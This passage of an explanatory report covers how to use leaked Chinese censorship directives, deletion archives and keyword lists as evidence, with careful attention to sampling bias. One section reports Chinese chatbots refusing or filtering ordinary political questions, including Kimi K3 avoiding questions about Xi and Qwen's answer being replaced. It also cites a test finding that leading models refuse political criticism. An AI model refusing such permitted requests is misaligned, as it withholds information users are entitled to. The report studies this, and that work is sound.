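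Some apparent over-blocking may be deliberate and temporary. In July 2026 England beat France 6–4 in the World Cup's third-place match, a score that matches the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, 4 June. According to Human Rights in China, a state television video about the match on Douyin had 197,000 likes and only 80 comments. The comments were almost certainly restricted, but a filter for "64" and an employee who anticipated the score would produce much the same result.

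### Controls inside chatbots

Developers can control what a Chinese chatbot says in two ways. They can train the model to avoid a subject, and they can add separate filters that check the user's question and the model's answer. Ablove and colleagues studied the filters by reading the data that passed between each chatbot and the user's browser. In March 2025 they asked five services 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times.

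| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

Filters on questions were very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese on every attempt. Filters on answers were less consistent. Counting each chatbot and language separately, 349 questions triggered a block on the answer at least once, but only 29 did so all five times. This is because a model words its answer differently each time, and the filter reacts only when something forbidden appears. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen sent the browser an answer naming Xi, and the page then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

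Regulation encourages this mixture of methods. According to China Media Project, a company registering a model with the CAC must submit at least 10,000 unsafe keywords and update the list at least weekly once the service is online. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that the rules also limit over-blocking, allowing a model to refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions. The companies most likely write those questions themselves, so a model can pass while refusing other harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

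In July 2026 the group Human Rights in China tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. It avoided questions about Xi, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject. It replied in detail when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. Without the underlying data traffic, we can't tell whether the model or a filter produced the refusals.

The contrast between Xi and Trump is also weaker evidence of Chinese control than it looks. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten leading models that month, including some from outside China. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, and 14 per cent of those involving more permissive countries.

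## Using the record as evidence in research and journalism

CDT's archive is good evidence of a particular order, block or deletion. Most people who consult it want to know something more general, such as which subjects worry the authorities or whether censorship is getting worse. The answers they get from it depend on how items reached the archive, and some studies have accounted for this better than others.

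### What do the authorities want suppressed?

The obvious method is to sort the leaked directives by subject and count them. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, has analysed more than 500 directives from CDT's archive. Its *China Media Bulletin* (2018) breaks down the 43 that leaked in 2017.

| Subject | Directives leaked in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Health and safety | 15 |
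| Media and censorship | 6 |
| Official wrongdoing | 6 |
| Foreign affairs | 5 |
| Reputation of the party or its officials | 3 |
| Everything else, including sport, Taiwan and the economy | 8 |

Health and safety here covers pollution, natural disasters, child abuse, an HIV scandal and reports of shoddy high-speed rail construction.

Samuel Wade, the executive editor of CDT's English edition, has pointed out that counts of leaked orders may reflect the leakers' priorities instead of the censors', because people leak the orders they find interesting or important enough to justify the risk. Freedom House accepts this for the media category, since journalists care about the censorship of journalism. It thinks the figures for official wrongdoing and foreign affairs are more likely to reflect what party leaders wanted, but it offers no test of this, and a journalist willing to leak secret orders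 would presumably care about official wrongdoing too.

A count of zero is even harder to interpret. None of the leaked 2017 directives specifically protected Xi Jinping's reputation, and Freedom House suggests that leakers may have thought the subject too dangerous. The LeTV file, which begins in March 2017, supports that explanation because it includes a template for reporting negative content about Xi.

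Changes from year to year need the same caution. Cook (2016), in *China's most censored news topics in 2015*, counted 21 directives on health and safety for that year. The number fell to 15 in 2017, but the subject's share of all leaked directives rose from about 26 to 35 per cent. If four of those 15 directives had been about something else, the share would have stayed the same. The decline in directives about the economy is easier to believe. The economy was the second most common subject in 2015, when the Chinese stock market crashed, but only one directive concerned it in 2017.

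Freedom House also found that nearly a third of the orders told outlets to play a story down. Some banned "hype" or special features, and others specified where a story could appear. After a scandal over abuse at a Shanghai daycare centre, for example, websites had to move related news past their third page. An article buried this way stays online and so never enters the 404 archive, and a researcher who looks only at deletions will miss the tactic.

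The most detailed academic study of the directives themselves, Tai's *China's Media Censorship* (2014), coded 1,403 directives that CDT had published between March 2007 and April 2013. More than 30 offices had issued them, and 80 per cent came from central bodies, mostly the Central Propaganda Department. Over the period, the authorities banned fewer reports outright and gave more instructions on how to cover a story. The office in charge of online news was more inclined to ban than the Central Propaganda Department, which supervised newspapers and broadcasters. Tai attributes this to news spreading faster online, which leaves less time to guide coverage. Local offices were more likely to suppress bad news about their own area, which could damage officials' careers.

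Tai acknowledges that the sample probably contains too many orders that covered popular subjects, came from central offices, or struck journalists as strict or unreasonable. Tai therefore relies on the proportions of different kinds of order and makes little use of the totals.

Proportions can mislead too, if some kinds of order leak more often than others. Suppose officials issue 100 bans and 100 instructions on how to cover a story, and journalists leak 10 per cent of the bans but only 5 per cent of the instructions. CDT would receive ten bans and five instructions, so bans would look twice as common as instructions when officials had issued equal numbers. The same bias would make Freedom House's figure of nearly a third for playing stories down too low. Tai's trend is more reliable, because a preference for leaking bans would create a false decline in bans only if that preference had changed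 over those six years.

Tai's comparison of central and local offices would be difficult to repeat for later years. According to Freedom House, leakers had become reluctant by 2017 to name the office behind an order.

Coding also cannot correct for self-censorship, because editors who avoid a subject on their own initiative may never receive an order about it. Journalists told Tai that such self-censorship happened mainly with local protests, and that the Central Propaganda Department would not risk staying silent on separatism or human rights. If they are right, a lack of directives is weakest as evidence when the subject is a local dispute.

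### Is censorship growing?

By Freedom House's count, 341 directives leaked in 2013 and 2014 together, 81 in 2015, 95 in 2016 and 43 in 2017. From an average of about 170 a year, that is a fall of three-quarters. It would be a mistake to read this as a relaxation of censorship, because the number of leaks depends on two things:

leaked directives = directives issued × share leaked

Only the number of leaked orders is known, not the number issued or the share that leaked. Hypothetically, if officials issued 1,700 orders a year in 2013 and 2014 and one in ten leaked, there would have been 170 leaks a year. The 43 leaks in 2017 could then mean that officials had cut back to 430 orders, with one in ten still leaking. They could also mean that officials still issued 1,700 orders but only one in 40 leaked, or that they doubled the number to 3,400 and one in 80 leaked.

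Evidence about the share of directives that leaked has to come from other sources. Xiao Qiang told Freedom House that officials had probably not reduced the number of orders, and that several sources had indicated to him that sharing them had become "far more dangerous than before". Freedom House adds that newsrooms had tightened their controls, that it was harder to be anonymous online, and that the authorities had punished people they suspected of passing secrets to foreign audiences. The new reluctance to name the issuing office fits this account. The CAC also posted more public announcements about online regulation in 2017 (176) than in 2016 (164), while the number of leaked directives more than halved. Announcements are not secret orders, but these figures give no sign that the regulator was doing less.

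The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to censorship. The Central Propaganda Department traditionally gave orders by telephone or in person, and often told editors not to take notes. According to an article from *The Australian* that China Digital Times reposted, officials responsible for the internet began emailing instructions because they had so many websites to deal with. Xiao Qiang said this made leaks easier.

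A single source can greatly change the number of directives recorded for a month. China Digital Times' *Minitrue 2017* (2017) covers just two directives for March of that year, even though China's annual legislative session took place that month. China Digital Times' *Minireview* (2019) reports that none arrived in February 2018. Then, in early March, someone leaked four consecutive days of telephoned instructions from propaganda officials in Henan province. They covered about 30 subjects, including the abolition of presidential term limits, genetically modified food, unemployment caused by AI and the anniversary of the disappearance of flight MH370. One researcher might count these as four directives and another as 30, which is another reason to be careful with totals from different studies.

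The 718 directives in the LeTV file average about 240 a year for a single company, more than five times the number CDT received from all its sources in 2017. The comparison shows how small CDT's usual sample is, but it can't be used to estimate the share of directives that leaked, because the two sets contain different kinds of order. Many of LeTV's directives demanded figures, samples or information about users, which only a platform could supply. Most of the 2017 leaks told media and websites how to handle particular stories.

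A late discovery can also change an apparent trend. If a researcher added LeTV's directives to the yearly totals, 2017 might change from the year with the fewest leaks to one of the years with the most. Early 2020 poses a similar problem. In November of that year, Wade announced that CDT had acquired and verified a collection of central directives to state media, which the authorities had issued almost daily during the first months of the pandemic. A chart of CDT's directives by date would show a jump in early 2020 even if officials had issued just as many in 2019.

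A better approach is to count something that does not depend on leakers. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, studied "scripted propaganda", government-written articles that newspapers have to reprint with few changes. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, the researchers searched 11 million articles from 46 newspapers for near-identical texts that at least ten papers had published on the same day. They then used more than 1,000 leaked directives from CDT to check that this pattern corresponded to official orders. Ordinary shared material, such as weather reports and football, rarely appeared in so many papers at once.

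On 90 per cent of days between 2012 and 2022, most party newspapers carried at least some scripted material. The share of their front pages given to scripted material rose from about 5 to about 20 per cent, and editors made fewer and fewer changes to the text. This is much stronger evidence of tightening control than any count of directives, because old newspapers are available whether or not anyone leaks the orders behind them.

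The method can miss orders that went to only a few papers, and an editor might reprint an official article out of caution without having received an order. The leaked directives can confirm the pattern only for the kinds of order that leak. The study measures what newspapers had to publish, so it doesn't show whether deletions on Weibo or WeChat increased. For commercial newspapers, SCCEI gives a rise from 4 to 6 per cent in one place and from 2 to 4 per cent in another, so the article itself is the better source for those figures.

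### Were the orders carried out?

CDT checks directives against official media, but most users' posts never appear there. Weiboscope, a University of Hong Kong project that tracks censorship on Weibo, provides a separate test. According to Freedom House, Weiboscope's 2017 data contain spikes in deletions and flagged keywords that match particular directives. Freedom House's examples are the medical parole and death of the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo in July, the Communist Party congress in October, and two stories from November, a daycare scandal and the mass eviction of migrants in Beijing.

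Freedom House gives no figures for the spikes, so readers can't judge how large they were or how closely they followed the orders. A more basic problem is that the news of Liu's death could have caused both the directive and the spike. Far more people than usual must have written about him when he died, so deletions would have risen even if Weibo had removed the same proportion of posts as before. Its reviewers would also have known without an order that he was a forbidden subject.

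A stronger test would take all 43 directives from 2017 and compare the proportion of posts that Weibo deleted before and after each order. Orders about minor local stories would be especially useful, since reviewers would be less likely to guess on their own that the stories were sensitive. However, the test would need reliable times. CDT's date may be the day an order leaked rather than the day it was issued, so deletions could appear to start before the order that caused them.

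Some directives contain evidence of poor compliance. One from April 2017 stated that it was the third about Guo Wengui, a billionaire who had fled abroad and was accusing senior officials of corruption. Freedom House infers that some recipients had been lax, though new allegations might also have prompted the reminder.

Newspaper coverage from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic can be compared more closely with LeTV's order of 2 January 2020 to follow official information about the outbreak in Wuhan. In a separate part of their study, Waight and colleagues examined 708 newspapers from that period. SCCEI reports that for most of the time before the Wuhan lockdown on 23 January, these papers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the virus, nearly all of them scripted. After the lockdown they published between 10,000 and 15,000 a day. LeTV is a video platform, so its directive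 can't have caused what the newspapers did, but they behaved as they would have if they had received a similar one.

### Which words do platforms block?

A researcher testing a Chinese service for censorship needs words to try. Citizen Lab combined 13 keyword lists, including CDT's, into one file for this purpose. The file records how many lists each term appears on, so a researcher with little time can start with the most widely blocked terms. Four terms appear on 12 of the 13 lists: "64", "Voice of America", "princelings" (the children of senior officials) and the name of the Tiananmen student leader Chai Ling.

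The file also has about 3,800 popular but non-sensitive terms, taken from the titles of widely read Chinese Wikipedia articles. These terms serve as controls. If a service returns nothing for either "Chai Ling" or a harmless film title, its search function may simply be broken.

The lists date from 2004 to 2014, so they can supply candidates for a new test but are poor evidence of what any company blocks today.

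A much larger collection comes from Citizen Lab's *An analysis of censorship in Chinese open source projects* (2018), which found more than 1,000 Chinese blacklists, with over 200,000 different keywords, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Many lists had more than 1,000 entries, so the programmers probably hadn't written them alone. Yet the lists had little in common, and the researchers could not establish where they came from.

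A word's appearance in the GitHub lists is weak evidence that it was censored, because a list in someone's code doesn't show that anybody used the program. A journalist could find almost any politically sensitive word among those 200,000 terms and accurately report that it is "on a Chinese blacklist". CDT's spreadsheet has far fewer terms, but they come from tests on a working platform. It makes sense to use the GitHub lists to find candidates and a live test to confirm them.

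### How reporters have checked leaked files

In 2020 a hacker group calling itself CCP Unmasked gave reporters files from the CAC's offices in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, and *The New York Times* examined the files together. They included more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other documents, along with files and code from Urun, a company that sells software for monitoring online opinion.

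The reporters wrote that they had independently verified "many" of the documents, and that CDT had obtained some of them separately. They did not explain their method or give a number for either group. Neither the CAC nor Urun responded to their questions.

How strongly the overlap with CDT suggests that the hackers' documents are authentic depends on how CDT got its copies. If an official or journalist sent CDT an order directly, the hackers can't have invented it, but if CDT's copy also came from the hackers, the match is not additional evidence. CDT has good reason not to reveal its sources, so outsiders can't determine where its copies came from.

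Other evidence supports the files. Government procurement records show that Urun had won at least two dozen contracts with local agencies and state-owned companies since 2016. One of the directives, from the first week of January 2020, required news websites to use only material published by the government. LeTV's directive of 2 January contained a similar instruction, but that file became public more than six years later, so hackers working in 2020 are unlikely to have copied from it.

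Files taken from an office in bulk have an advantage over CDT's usual leaks because nobody had to decide that each order was worth the risk of leaking. The Hangzhou files include plenty of dull material, such as reports on construction noise and flooding in a train station, so they give a better idea of what censors do on an ordinary day. But they come from only one city, and the hackers may have held some back.

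The reliability of the documents also varies with their purpose. An order not to send push notifications about the death of the doctor Li Wenliang is direct evidence of what officials wanted. So is the scorecard for local websites, which started each quarter with 100 points. Two sites lost ten points for "illegal information" about the epidemic. But when one district reported to its superiors that its paid commenters had been "effectively eliminating city residents' panic", its officials were describing their own success. A reporter can cite the district's account as proof that officials hired commenters, but not that the comments calmed anybody.

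Most journalism based on CDT's record uses a few documents at a time. In October 2021, Voice of America covered the directives on the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou's return from Canada. The directives told media to keep their treatment of the circumstances "low key and watered-down". According to *China Media Directives Reveal Granular Detail of State Censorship* (Scott, 2021), the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the constitution protects freedom of speech, but the reply, as quoted, did not mention the directives. Asking the authorities for comment is fair to them, but it rarely helps to verify a document.

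Counts from the 404 archive need more care. After police in Chengdu detained journalists over a WeChat report about local officials, China Media Project cited CDT's count of 21 articles on the case deleted in five days, and noted that this was nearly double the number CDT had added on all subjects the previous December. The 21 deleted articles are solid evidence of heavy deletion, but the comparison with December is weaker because CDT's editors were probably watching this case closely and saving more articles than usual.

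### Citing an item from the archive

The order on coverage of Donald Trump's inauguration, which Freedom House quotes, is a typical item. China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2017) gives the date 20 January 2017, a link to the Chinese text and the name of the translator. When citing an item like this:

- Link to the Chinese as well as the English, and check any phrase that matters to the argument.
- Write that CDT dates the order to 20 January, not that officials issued it that day.
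- Name the issuing office if CDT does. If it doesn't, write "an unnamed authority" and look for evidence of how widely the order applied. This one required "all regions, all websites" to comply.
- State who received the order, because an instruction to newspapers may not have applied to users' posts.
- Describe any evidence that recipients obeyed, or make clear that you have none.
- For a blocked word, give the platform and the date of the test. For a deleted article, give its original address, and write that it "disappeared" unless you know who removed it.
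- If you cite a total, explain what counts as one directive and when you counted, and don't present it as the number of orders issued.
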